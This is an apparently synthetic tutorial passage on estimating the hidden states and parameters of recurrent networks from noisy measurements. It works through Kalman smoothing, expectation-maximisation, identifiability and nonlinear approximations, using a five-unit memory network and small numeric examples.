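# Recovering the hidden dynamics of recurrent networks from noisy observations

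## Inferring a recurrent network from noisy outputs

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one time step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The rule that turns one state into the next defines the network's dynamics. Often an observer can't see the state or the rule and has only noisy measurements that depend on the state. Neuroscientists are in this position when they record a small share of the cells in a brain area. To recover the network, they have to use the same measurements to estimate both the path that the hidden state took and the parameters of the rule.

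### The network as a state-space model

Statisticians and engineers write such problems as a state-space model, which consists of two equations:

zₜ = F(zₜ₋₁, sₜ) + εₜ

xₜ = G(zₜ) + ηₜ

Here zₜ is the hidden state at time t, sₜ is any external input, and xₜ is the measurement. The transition rule F produces the next state, and the observation map G links the state to the measurement. Process noise εₜ disturbs the state, so its effect carries forward into later states. Observation noise ηₜ affects only a single measurement. In most models, both are Gaussian and independent across time steps.

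The model needs both process noise and observation noise. *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models* (Roweis and Ghahramani, 1999) points out that when F and G are linear, a state without process noise would either shrink to zero or grow exponentially. Without observation noise, the state would no longer be hidden.

A small network serves as the running example. Durstewitz (2017), in *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, trained five units to remember which of two cues they had received. Cue 1 is an input to unit 1, and cue 2 is an input to unit 2. Five time steps after cue 1, unit 3 has to produce six 1s in a row while unit 4 produces six 0s. After cue 2 the two units swap patterns. Durstewitz then ran the trained network with noise for 20 trials of each kind. Each trial lasted 20 steps, which gives 800 time steps of data from a system whose workings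 are fully known. The two equations become:

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(0, zₜ₋₁ − θ) + sₜ + εₜ

xₜ = B max(0, zₜ − θ) + ηₜ

The matrix A is diagonal, and each of its five entries sets how much of its previous state one unit keeps. W holds the 20 weights between different units. A unit affects the others only by the amount that its state exceeds a threshold θ, which is zero in this network. B mixes the above-threshold activity into the measurements. The update rule is linear as long as no unit crosses its threshold, so this is a piecewise-linear recurrent network, or PLRNN. A unit's state is analogous to a neuron's membrane potential, which does not show up in a recording of spikes until it passes the firing threshold.

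### Three estimation tasks

When the parameters are known and only the states are missing, Roweis and Ghahramani call the problem inference. A typical case is tracking an object by radar, where the transition rule comes from physics and the unknown states are the object's positions and momenta.

In a toy version of the memory network, the state is either "cue 1" or "cue 2", with equal probability at the start, and stays the same throughout a trial. The first measurement has probability 0.8 if the state is cue 1 and 0.1 if it is cue 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cue 1 is then 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. This is a filtered estimate because it uses only the observations so far. The second measurement has probability 0.2 if the state is cue 1 and 0.6 if it is cue 2. It lowers the probability that the state was cue 1 at the time of the first measurement to 0.08/0.11, or about 0.73. This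 is a smoothed estimate because it uses the whole sequence of observations.

Smoothing matters for the five-unit network because, while a unit is below its threshold, its value affects only its own later states, not the measurements or the other units. If the unit rises above threshold a few steps later, the timing and size of the rise give information about how far below it had been. A smoother can use those later measurements to estimate the earlier value, while a filter uses only the measurements available at the time.

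The toy example also yields the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameters assigns to the observed data. Adding over both possible states gives 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. If another set of parameters gave the same two measurements a probability of 0.2, maximum-likelihood estimation would select it over the first. In the real network the states are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral over every path that the five units could take. Each path contributes the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each transition, and each measurement given the state at that time. With Gaussian noise, a path therefore contributes less the further it departs from F's predictions or from the data. The assumed noise levels determine how much each kind of departure reduces the contribution. Durstewitz notes that small process noise relative to observation noise favours states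 that follow the transition rule closely, while the opposite ratio favours states that fit the measurements.

If the states are known but the parameters are not, the task is mostly regression. The 40 trials contain 760 transitions from one step to the next, which give 760 equations per unit for five unknowns, one from A and four from W. The leftover errors estimate the process noise, and a similar regression of the measurements on the states estimates B and the observation noise. The regression has a unique answer if the states vary enough. If unit 5 never rose above its threshold, for instance, the data would contain no information about its influence on the others.

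In practice, usually neither the states nor the parameters are known. The five-unit network has 4,000 unknown state values over its 800 steps, as well as unknown weights and noise levels. Estimating either set would be manageable if the other were known, so expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two. On the memory network, Durstewitz found close estimates of each set when given the true values of the other.

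Roweis and Ghahramani observe that people who learn parameters from data often do not care about particular hidden states. A speech model, for example, has to assign high likelihood to speech, but its internal variables need not mean anything. Researchers who reconstruct a network also want to interpret the states and the transition rule, even though they did not know in advance what the states were.

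### Fixed points and Jacobians

Much of that interpretation starts from fixed points. A fixed point is a state that F maps to itself, so a network in that state stays there unless noise or new input moves it. The point is stable if the network returns to it after a small push and unstable if the network moves away. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a one-bit memory, whose output has to match the sign of the latest input pulse. Two stable fixed points hold the two possible values, and an unstable one lies between them. A large enough pulse carries the state past the unstable point, and the state then settles at the other stable one.

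An analyst can find every fixed point of a PLRNN exactly. Each of the five units is either above or below its threshold, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The rule is linear within each combination, so the analyst solves a set of linear equations and keeps the solution only if it agrees with the assumed combination. Because all thresholds in the trained memory network are zero, it can have only one stable fixed point, so it cannot store the two cues as separate resting states. Durstewitz lists hand-picked weights and thresholds that give a five-unit network three stable fixed points. Whether brains hold short-term memories in several stable states or in one slowly decaying pattern is disputed, and estimated dynamics might settle the question.

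The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F, shows how slow the decay is because it describes how small changes in the state grow or shrink over one step. For the memory network it equals A plus the columns of W that belong to units above threshold. A fixed point is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues there have absolute value below 1. An eigenvalue of 0.5 leaves about a thousandth of a disturbance after ten steps, whereas an eigenvalue of 0.99 leaves about 90 per cent. A network with a single stable fixed point can therefore retain a trace of the cue for some time if one eigenvalue lies just below 1.

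### Identifiability

All of this assumes that the data determine a single transition rule. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give the observations different probability distributions. The memory network is not identifiable. Suppose we double the starting state, incoming weights and size of the process noise for unit 5, which receives no cue, and halve its outgoing weights and its column in B. Its hidden state is then twice as large at every step, but the measurements have exactly the same distribution as before, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. Durstewitz therefore fixes the process noise at an arbitrary value before estimating the other parameters. A fully linear network is even less constrained, because any invertible mixing of the hidden states can go undetected.

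Some ambiguities concern the mechanism itself and are more likely to mislead people than the rescaling of a unit. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) discusses three models of how a brain circuit reaches a decision. In the first, the input drives a state that would otherwise decay to a single resting point. In the second, the state accumulates evidence along a line and stays wherever it stops. In the third, the state settles into one of two stable states. The three models have different fixed points but can produce indistinguishable trajectories, so a model fitted to such data may predict them well and still have the wrong mechanism.

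### Three kinds of access to a trained network

How serious these problems are depends on what the observer can see. An analyst with full access to an artificial network can read every weight and activation, so they do not need to estimate the transition rule and can go straight to the 32 sets of equations. Even then, the network can be hard to understand. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained a network of 50 units to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a context cue. They could read all of its weights, but the structure responsible for its choices was still not obvious from them.

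With partial access, the observer has noisy activations from some of the units, and the rest are hidden. Movellan, Mineiro and Williams (2002) describe this case for noisy recurrent networks in *A Monte Carlo EM Approach for Partially Observable Diffusion Processes*. Brain recordings are similar but present two further difficulties. Some instruments, such as EEG, record a combined signal from many cells. The inputs to a brain area are also usually unknown, as Versteeg and colleagues stress, so an analyst may attribute activity that came from outside to the network's own dynamics, or the reverse.

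An observer of the memory network might see only the outputs of units 3 and 4. Two numbers from a single moment cannot determine five hidden variables, but successive outputs depend on the same evolving state. Roweis and Ghahramani state that, for linear models with full-rank matrices and known parameters, inferring k hidden variables from τ consecutive observations of p numbers is well defined as long as k ≤ τp. Two outputs would therefore need at least three time steps to cover five hidden variables. In *Learning Nonlinear Dynamical Systems using an EM Algorithm*, Ghahramani and Roweis addressed the harder problem in which the transition rule was also unknown. Their test system had one input, one hidden variable and one output, and the algorithm received only the inputs and outputs.

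### Why estimate a network with readable weights

One reason to infer the dynamics of an artificial network that could be inspected directly is to test methods meant for brains, whose true dynamics are unknown. Versteeg and colleagues train networks on tasks, simulate spikes from their activity, and fit other models to the spikes alone. They can then compare the inferred dynamics directly with the originals. Older tests mostly used standard mathematical systems such as the Lorenz attractor, which receive little or no external input and perform no task. Success on them does not show that a method can separate a circuit's own dynamics from its inputs.

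These tests are necessary because agreement with the data is weak evidence that a model has the right dynamics. Tolle and colleagues distinguish reconstruction accuracy from rollout accuracy. In reconstruction, the model infers its states from the same observations that it then reproduces. In a rollout, it receives only an initial state and runs forward without further observations. A model with a poor transition rule can still reconstruct observations accurately, because inference keeps correcting its states to match the data.

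The other reason is to obtain a smaller model. Langdon and Engel fitted a circuit of eight nodes to the activity and choices of their 50-unit network, without using its weights. The small circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in activity on test data. In it, each context node inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant stimulus, which suggested an explanation that was hard to see in the full weight matrix. Because the large network's weights were available, Langdon and Engel could then look for the same structure there and perturb it. Their method is related to the state-space approach, but it is not an instance of EM because it minimises squared error and includes no process noise. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compresses the activity of other trained networks to 30 dimensions and then applies the same kind of fit.

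### From linear systems to recurrent networks

The first methods were for linear systems. Kalman published the standard filter in 1960, and Rauch and colleagues added smoothing within a few years. Shumway and Stoffer (1982), in *An Approach to Time Series Smoothing and Forecasting Using the EM Algorithm*, combined Kalman smoothing with EM to also estimate the parameters, and applied the method to an economic series. Ghahramani and Hinton introduced the procedure to neural network researchers in 1996 with *Parameter Estimation for Linear Dynamical Systems*. At the end of that decade, Ghahramani and Roweis extended it to nonlinear transition rules. Briegel and Tresp did the same independently, using multilayer neural networks for the unknown functions. Movellan and colleagues then added noise to standard recurrent networks and trained them with a sampling version of EM. They attributed the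 disappointing record of recurrent networks in speech recognition to an implicit likelihood too simple for natural signals. Durstewitz (2017) used a piecewise-linear recurrent network as the hidden part of a state-space model, with most of the calculations in closed form. Neuroscientists also fit other models with hidden dynamics to recordings, including switching linear systems, sequential autoencoders and Gaussian-process models. Tolle and colleagues have proved that a broad nonlinear class of state-space models is identifiable up to an affine change of coordinates. However, according to *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026), useful models of neural populations are still hard to define and estimate after almost two decades of work.

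## Expectation-maximisation in the linear case

EM starts from a guess at the parameters, then alternates between inferring the states (the E-step) and re-estimating the parameters (the M-step) until the estimates stop changing. When the model is linear and its noise is Gaussian, both steps have exact solutions.

### A lower bound on the log-likelihood

Let X stand for all the observations, Z for a path of hidden states and θ for the parameters. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

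ℓ(θ) = log p(X | θ) = log ∫ p(X, Z | θ) dZ

The integral sits inside the logarithm, so the expression does not split into separate terms for the transitions and the measurements. EM works with a lower bound that does split. Take any probability distribution q over paths, and multiply and divide the integrand by q(Z). By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, which gives

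ℓ(θ) ≥ ∫ q(Z) log [p(X, Z | θ) / q(Z)] dZ = L(q, θ)

In the toy version of the memory network, the two states had joint probabilities of 0.08 and 0.03 with the data, so the likelihood was 0.11. If q gives each state a probability of one half, the ratios inside the logarithm are 0.16 and 0.06, and the bound equals log 0.098. If q gives the states their smoothed probabilities, 0.08/0.11 and 0.03/0.11, both ratios are 0.11 and the bound equals the log-likelihood. In general, the gap between ℓ and L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the distribution of the states given the data. This divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they agree.

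The E-step therefore sets q to p(Z | X, θₖ), the distribution of the states given the data and the current parameters θₖ. The M-step holds q fixed and chooses the θₖ₊₁ that maximises L. Together they give

ℓ(θₖ) = L(q, θₖ) ≤ L(q, θₖ₊₁) ≤ ℓ(θₖ₊₁)

The equality holds because the E-step closed the gap between L and the log-likelihood. The first inequality holds because the M-step maximised L, and the second because L is a lower bound for every θ. So the likelihood cannot fall from one iteration to the next. Roweis and Ghahramani note that this often confuses people, because the M-step maximises the expected joint log-probability of states and data, while the aim is to increase the likelihood of the data alone.

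Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, stress that both steps increase the same function L, and use this to justify variants that only partly complete each step. The likelihood itself is guaranteed not to fall only if the E-step is exact. If q is approximate, as it is for most nonlinear networks, L(q, θₖ) starts below ℓ(θₖ), and the likelihood can fall while the bound L rises.

### The E-step: Kalman filter and smoother

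Without external inputs, the linear-Gaussian model is

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ N(0, Q)

xₜ = B zₜ + ηₜ, with ηₜ ~ N(0, R)

and the first state z₁ is also Gaussian. Here A is a full matrix. The five-unit memory network would take this form if all its units stayed above threshold, with the sum of its diagonal matrix and its weight matrix W in the place of A. Other recurrent networks behave like a linear model close to an operating point, as Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, show for networks with fixed random recurrent weights.

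Linear transformations and sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so the states given the data are also Gaussian and are fully described by their means and covariances. A 20-step trial of five units has 100 unknown state values, whose joint covariance matrix is 100 by 100. The Kalman filter and the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother compute the parts of this matrix that EM needs one time step at a time, using 5-by-5 matrices.

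The filter runs forward. Let mₜ and Vₜ be the mean and covariance of zₜ given the observations up to time t, and let a superscript minus mark the prediction made before xₜ arrives:

m⁻ₜ = A mₜ₋₁

V⁻ₜ = A Vₜ₋₁ Aᵀ + Q

Kₜ = V⁻ₜ Bᵀ (B V⁻ₜ Bᵀ + R)⁻¹

mₜ = m⁻ₜ + Kₜ (xₜ − B m⁻ₜ)

Vₜ = V⁻ₜ − Kₜ B V⁻ₜ

The gain Kₜ determines how far the new observation moves the estimate. It is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the measurement is noisy. If an observation is missing, the filter keeps the prediction, and Shumway and Stoffer designed their method for series with such gaps. The prediction errors eₜ = xₜ − B m⁻ₜ, which have covariance Sₜ = B V⁻ₜ Bᵀ + R, also give the log-likelihood, ℓ = −½ Σₜ (log |2πSₜ| + eₜᵀ Sₜ⁻¹ eₜ).

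The smoother then runs backward from the last time step, where the filtered estimate already uses all the data. Hats mark estimates given the whole sequence:

Jₜ = Vₜ Aᵀ (V⁻ₜ₊₁)⁻¹

m̂ₜ = mₜ + Jₜ (m̂ₜ₊₁ − m⁻ₜ₊₁)

V̂ₜ = Vₜ + Jₜ (V̂ₜ₊₁ − V⁻ₜ₊₁) Jₜᵀ

If the next state turns out higher than the filter predicted, the smoother also revises its estimate of the current state, by an amount that Jₜ determines. The covariance between neighbouring states, Cov(zₜ, zₜ₋₁), equals V̂ₜ Jₜ₋₁ᵀ.

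### The M-step: regression with uncertain states

The M-step uses the same regressions as for known states, but replaces each product of states by its expected value. It needs three moments, written here with angle brackets for the expectation given all the data:

⟨zₜ⟩ = m̂ₜ

⟨zₜ zₜᵀ⟩ = m̂ₜ m̂ₜᵀ + V̂ₜ

⟨zₜ zₜ₋₁ᵀ⟩ = m̂ₜ m̂ₜ₋₁ᵀ + Cov(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)

For a sequence of length T, the updates are

A = (Σ ⟨zₜ zₜ₋₁ᵀ⟩) (Σ ⟨zₜ₋₁ zₜ₋₁ᵀ⟩)⁻¹

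Q = Σ (⟨zₜ zₜᵀ⟩ − A ⟨zₜ₋₁ zₜᵀ⟩) / (T − 1)

B = (Σ xₜ ⟨zₜ⟩ᵀ) (Σ ⟨zₜ zₜᵀ⟩)⁻¹

R = Σ (xₜ xₜᵀ − B ⟨zₜ⟩ xₜᵀ) / T

The sums for A and Q run from t = 2 to T, and those for B and R from t = 1. The new mean and covariance of the first state are m̂₁ and V̂₁. The expected log-probability separates into one part for A and Q, one for B and R, and one for the first state, so each part has its own closed-form maximum (Sunil and Balasingam, 2026, *An Objective Performance Evaluation of the LSTM Networks in Time Series Classification*). With several trials, the sums for A, B, Q and R also run over trials.

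### One iteration by hand

In a simple example, a single hidden variable follows zₜ = a zₜ₋₁ + εₜ and is observed as xₜ = zₜ + ηₜ. Both noise variances are 1, and z₁ has mean 0 and variance 1. The observations are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. The only unknown parameter is a, whose estimate starts at 0.5.

At the first step the prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, so the gain is 0.5 and the filtered mean lies halfway between 0 and 1.0, with variance 0.5. The prediction for the second step has mean 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and variance 0.25 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.125. The gain is 1.125/2.125 = 0.529, and the filtered mean is 0.25 + 0.529 × (0.6 − 0.25) = 0.435. The third step works the same way.

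Going backward, J₂ = 0.529 × 0.5/1.132 = 0.234. The third state came out 0.150 above its prediction, so the smoother raises the second mean by 0.234 × 0.150 = 0.035. Similarly, J₁ = 0.222 and the first mean rises by 0.049. Variances are in brackets:

| Time | Observation | Predicted | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 (1) | 0.500 (0.500) | 0.549 (0.469) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.250 (1.125) | 0.435 (0.529) | 0.470 (0.497) |
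| 3 | 0.5 | 0.218 (1.132) | 0.368 (0.531) | 0.368 (0.531) |

The covariance between the first two states is 0.222 × 0.497 = 0.110, and between the last two it is 0.234 × 0.531 = 0.124. The M-step then needs two sums:

⟨z₂z₁⟩ + ⟨z₃z₂⟩ = (0.258 + 0.110) + (0.173 + 0.124) ≈ 0.666

⟨z₁²⟩ + ⟨z₂²⟩ = (0.301 + 0.469) + (0.221 + 0.497) ≈ 1.488

The new value of a is 0.666/1.488, or about 0.447. The log-likelihood rises slightly, from −4.156 to −4.153.

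The correct update for a combines the smoothed means with the remaining uncertainty about the states. Treating the smoothed means as the true states gives a regression estimate of 0.431/0.523, or about 0.82, and lowers the log-likelihood to −4.223. A second round of this takes a to 0.94. The smoothed means form a much more regular path than the states themselves would, because the smoother has averaged out most of the noise. For the uncertain part of the states, the covariances add up to 0.234 and the variances to 0.966, a ratio of only 0.24.

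The error in the noise estimate is even larger. If the M-step also updated the process noise variance, the full formula would give 0.54, while the means alone would give about 0.0004. An analyst who used only the means would conclude that the system follows its transition rule almost perfectly.

### Local maxima, slow convergence and ties

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can converge to a local maximum or a saddle point instead of the maximum-likelihood estimate. Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, proved that, under conditions that many models meet, EM can converge only to stationary points of the likelihood, where its slope is zero. EM is guaranteed to reach the maximum-likelihood estimate if the likelihood has a single peak and meets a smoothness condition, but few people fitting a state-space model can check that in advance.

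The algorithm cannot escape some starting values. If B starts at zero and the first state has mean zero, the observations carry no information about the states, so every smoothed mean is zero and the regression returns B = 0 again. If Q starts at zero, every path that the smoother allows follows the current A exactly, so the regression returns the same A with no leftover error, however badly that A fits the data.

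The usual precaution is to run EM from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Sunil and Balasingam used 50 random starts for a model with only one hidden variable. *A Markov-switching dynamic matrix factor model for the high-dimensional matrix time series* (2025) instead uses a separate procedure to find one good starting point. Roweis and Ghahramani suggest choosing the initial values as if there were no observation noise. Principal component analysis of the data then gives B and the states, and an ordinary regression on the states gives A. None of these methods proves that the best result is the global maximum.

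EM can also be slow. In the scalar example, the second iteration gives 0.420, and later ones approach 0.391, where the likelihood peaks. The speed depends on how much information the hidden states would have added about the parameter a, measured by the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the states were visible, the expected curvature would be about 1.47, but with only the noisy observations it is about 0.69. About 53 per cent of the information is missing, so each iteration near the peak leaves about 53 per cent of the error. With noisier measurements, the missing share approaches one and EM almost stops improving the estimate.

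In models with several parameters, some converge much later than others. *Extended Kalman Smoothing of Free Spin Precession Signals* (2025), which applies EM to magnetic field measurements, reports that the process noise covariance Q was the slowest to converge. This makes sense because a small Q keeps the smoothed path close to the current transition rule, so the next estimate of Q is also small. *EM-KalmanNet* (2026), on tracking, counts the repeated forward and backward passes as a drawback of standard EM. For factor analysis, the linear model without dynamics, Roweis and Ghahramani acknowledge that a quasi-Newton optimiser usually converges faster.

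Even the global maximum may not be unique, because changing the coordinates of the hidden state does not change the likelihood. A high likelihood also does not guarantee an informative model. In the model without dynamics, an unrestricted R allows a perfect but useless solution in which B is zero and observation noise accounts for all the covariance in the data. Adding dynamics helps because noise independent across time steps cannot produce correlations between successive observations. EM also returns only a single estimate of the parameters. Ghahramani and Roweis point out that it does not estimate their uncertainty, whereas the older approach of tracking parameters with a filter does.

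### Subspace identification and finite-sample guarantees

Linear systems also allow an alternative that needs no starting guess. In the scalar model at steady state, the covariance between observations one step apart is a times the variance of the state, and the covariance between observations two steps apart is a² times that variance. Observation noise doesn't affect either covariance because it is independent from step to step, so the ratio of the second to the first is a.

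Subspace identification, also called spectral identification, extends this idea to many dimensions. *Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods* (He, Ziemann and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. The analyst first regresses a window of future outputs on past outputs and inputs, while accounting for future inputs. The past can influence the future only through the current state, so the true matrix of coefficients for the past has a rank equal to the number of hidden variables. A singular value decomposition then splits the estimated matrix into a map from the past to the state and a map from the state to the future. Finally, the analyst reads the system matrices off these maps or obtains them by another regression. The procedure involves no iterative search that could end at a local maximum. However, He and colleagues note that when a system has external inputs,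 subspace methods are less accurate than methods that minimise prediction error directly.

The same work bounds the error for a finite amount of data. With N samples from one trajectory, the errors in the transition, input and observation matrices shrink in proportion to 1/√N once N passes a minimum that depends on the size of the problem. The bound assumes a stable system with independent Gaussian noise and random Gaussian inputs. The system must also be minimal, meaning that inputs or noise excite every hidden variable and that each one eventually affects the outputs. The matrices are recovered only up to an invertible change of coordinates for the hidden variables.

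Without inputs, only process noise excites the system. Sun, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Subspace Identification for Stochastic Systems*, analyse this case for N independent trajectories and again find an error rate of about 1/√N for the matrices. Their error bound for the eigenvalues of A shrinks much more slowly, as N^(−1/(2n)) for n hidden variables. With five hidden variables, halving that bound would take 1,024 times as many trajectories. Real errors may shrink faster than this upper bound, but in simulations of two masses joined by springs, the eigenvalue errors did fall more slowly than the errors in the regression matrix. This makes it harder to infer stability or the length of a memory from the eigenvalues. Sun and colleagues also assume that n is known and that the eigenvalues are real, distinct and between −1 and 1, which excludes most oscillating systems.

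Recovering many hidden variables from a few outputs takes a lot of data. Sun and colleagues show that the amount needed grows faster than any polynomial in the ratio of hidden variables to outputs. Large recordings also need more data as outputs are added. Zhang, Talebi and Li (2024), in *Learning Low-dimensional Latent Dynamics from High-dimensional Observations*, study systems with many noisy outputs and few hidden variables. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to the number of outputs divided by ε², and they prove that no method can avoid this linear dependence on the number of outputs. Most of these samples are needed to learn how the outputs depend on the state. If the same electrodes record an animal during several tasks, an analyst can pool the sessions to learn this dependence once. These results, too, assume stable, minimal systems and random inputs.

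Ordinary gradient training can have similar guarantees. In *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a two-layer linear network to predict future outputs from a window of past inputs and outputs. Up to a change of coordinates, its hidden layer approximates the Kalman filter's state estimates, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T for a trajectory of length T. Every stationary point of the training objective is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of descent. The assumptions are Gaussian noise and inputs, an observable state and dynamics that do not explode. The network learns to filter but does not directly return A, Q or R.

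Subspace and related spectral methods give estimates close to the true matrices when data are plentiful, so they can also supply the starting point for EM. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* (2025) does this for data from several linear systems. A tensor decomposition first estimates the system matrices and the share of trajectories from each system. EM with a Kalman smoother then refines these estimates and also estimates the noise covariances, which the first stage does not recover.

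## Expectation-maximisation for nonlinear recurrent networks

The Kalman smoother is exact only because linear rules turn Gaussian states into Gaussian states, which a threshold does not do. Suppose a single hidden unit has a Gaussian state z with mean 0 and variance 1, the measurement is max(0, z) plus noise of variance 1, and the observer reads 1.0. If the unit was above threshold, the reading carries information about its value, and the likely values lie around 0.5. If it was below, every value gives the same expected reading, so this side of the distribution keeps the shape it had before the measurement. The posterior, the distribution of the state given the data, therefore consists of pieces from two different Gaussians, with about 58 per cent of the probability above the threshold and 42 per cent below.

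For M units over T time steps, the posterior can have 2^(M×T) pieces, so a single 20-step trial of the five-unit memory network has up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Durstewitz notes that the integrals can be computed analytically, but that there are far too many of them in almost any case of interest. Smooth nonlinearities don't divide the state space into regions, but they also make the posterior non-Gaussian, and it usually has no closed form. EM for nonlinear networks therefore needs an approximate E-step.

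### Extended Kalman smoothing

Ghahramani and Roweis kept the Kalman smoother and approximated the model. At each time step, their algorithm uses the derivatives of F and G at the current state estimate in place of the matrices A and B of a linear system. The forward and backward passes are otherwise unchanged, and one E-step takes little more computation than in the linear case.

When F is unknown, the M-step also becomes harder because it has to average a nonlinear function over uncertain states. Ghahramani and Roweis avoid this problem by building F and G from radial basis functions, which are Gaussian bumps centred at different points in the state space. The average of a bump over a Gaussian state has a closed form, so the M-step can find the bumps' weights by solving a set of linear equations.

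The approximation fails when the slope at the estimate poorly describes the function over the range of plausible states. A threshold is an extreme case. If the predicted state of a single unit is −0.25, the slope of max(0, z) there is zero, and so is the Kalman gain. Even a reading of 5, which is very unlikely unless the unit was above threshold, would leave the estimate at −0.25. The next linearisation starts from this wrong estimate, so errors can build up along the sequence. Durstewitz makes this criticism of a later method by Yu and colleagues, who combined extended Kalman filtering with EM to fit a recurrent network to spike counts.

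Ghahramani and Roweis saw an advantage in EM over older filtering methods because its updates are always meant to increase the likelihood, which keeps learning stable. With a linearised E-step, however, the likelihood is not guaranteed to rise. The method is still used for some physical systems. For example, *Extended Kalman Smoothing of Free Spin Precession Signals* applies it to magnetic field measurements.

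### Particle methods

A particle filter represents the distribution of the state by a large set of samples, called particles. In the bootstrap version, each time step has three parts:

1. Weight every particle by the probability that it gives to the current measurement.
2. Draw a new set of particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights.
3. Move each new particle one step forward with the transition rule and fresh process noise.

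Weighted averages over the particles estimate any quantity the M-step needs, including the average above-threshold activity. The method needs no derivatives, and its estimates approach the exact filtered values as the number of particles grows.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Durstewitz used 10,000 particles for a three-unit network over 750 time steps, or about 7.5 million simulated transitions in one pass. EM would need another pass after every change to the parameters. The bootstrap filter also does not use later observations, so smoothing takes extra work. With many hidden variables or precise measurements, nearly all particles may fit the data poorly. A few then receive almost all the weight, and the remaining samples no longer represent the distribution.

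Movellan and colleagues accepted the cost of sampling, whereas Durstewitz used the particle filter only to check a faster approximation.

### The most probable path

The faster approximation is a global Laplace approximation. It treats all units and time steps together rather than linearising the model one step at a time. It searches for the most probable path of hidden states and then places a single Gaussian around that path.

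With all thresholds at zero, as in the memory network, and φ(z) = max(0, z), the model is

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W φ(zₜ₋₁) + sₜ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ N(0, Q)

xₜ = B φ(zₜ) + ηₜ, with ηₜ ~ N(0, R)

The first state has mean μ + s₁ and covariance Q. Let Dₜ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit above threshold at time t and a 0 for each unit below. Then φ(zₜ) = Dₜ zₜ, and the transition matrix at time t is Fₜ = A + W Dₜ. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a path together with the data is

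−½ (z₁ − μ − s₁)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (z₁ − μ − s₁)

− ½ Σₜ₌₂ (zₜ − Fₜ₋₁ zₜ₋₁ − sₜ)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (zₜ − Fₜ₋₁ zₜ₋₁ − sₜ)

− ½ Σₜ₌₁ (xₜ − B Dₜ zₜ)ᵀ R⁻¹ (xₜ − B Dₜ zₜ)

If we knew which units were above threshold at each step, this expression would be quadratic in the states. Its peak would then be the solution of a linear system H z = v, where z contains all the states in one long vector. Setting the derivative to zero gives the blocks of H and v:

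Hₜ,ₜ = Q⁻¹ + Fₜᵀ Q⁻¹ Fₜ + Dₜ Bᵀ R⁻¹ B Dₜ

Hₜ,ₜ₊₁ = −Fₜᵀ Q⁻¹

vₜ = Q⁻¹ sₜ − Fₜᵀ Q⁻¹ sₜ₊₁ + Dₜ Bᵀ R⁻¹ xₜ

At t = 1, v has an additional term Q⁻¹ μ, and at t = T the terms with Fₜ drop out. For one trial of the memory network, H is a 100-by-100 matrix, but only neighbouring time steps share non-zero blocks. The time to solve the system therefore grows linearly with sequence length, as for the Kalman smoother.

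Since the combination of units above threshold is unknown, Durstewitz's algorithm guesses it and corrects the guess:

1. Draw random states and note which of them are above threshold.
2. Solve H z = v for that combination.
3. Find the states that came out on the wrong side of the threshold, flip their entries in Dₜ, and go back to step 2.

The search succeeds when the solution agrees with the combination that produced it.

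The scalar example from the linear case shows how this works. A single unit again follows zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + εₜ with noise variances of 1, but now the observer sees max(0, zₜ) plus noise. The first two readings are 1.0 and 0.6. Suppose the search starts by assuming that the unit was above threshold at the first step and below it at the second. The second reading then has no influence, and the solution is z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.25. This contradicts the assumption that z₂ was below threshold. After the flip, the equations are

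2.25 z₁ − 0.5 z₂ = 1.0

−0.5 z₁ + 2 z₂ = 0.6

and the solution is z₁ = 0.541 and z₂ = 0.435. Both are positive, as assumed, so the search ends. These are also the values that a Kalman smoother would give for two readings, because within this region the model is linear.

If the second reading is −0.4, the search never converges, because assuming z₂ is above threshold gives z₂ = −0.09 and assuming it is below gives z₂ = 0.25. The peak is at the threshold, where the two regions meet. In such cases, Durstewitz sets the problematic state to the threshold and solves for the others, which here gives z₂ = 0 and z₁ = 0.444.

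Mathematicians have proved that a similar search always finishes for a related class of problems, but the matrix H does not generally meet their conditions. Durstewitz therefore also stops the search if it returns to an earlier combination or if the states move too far onto the wrong side. In his simulations it usually took fewer than ten rounds and left under 3 per cent of the states on the wrong side. A path that still has these violations may not even be a local peak. Flipping only the worst violation in each round took about ten times as many rounds but was more stable when the parameters were also unknown, so he used it for the full EM algorithm. On recordings from rat cortex, the number of rounds grew at most linearly with the number of hidden units.

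### Covariances and the M-step

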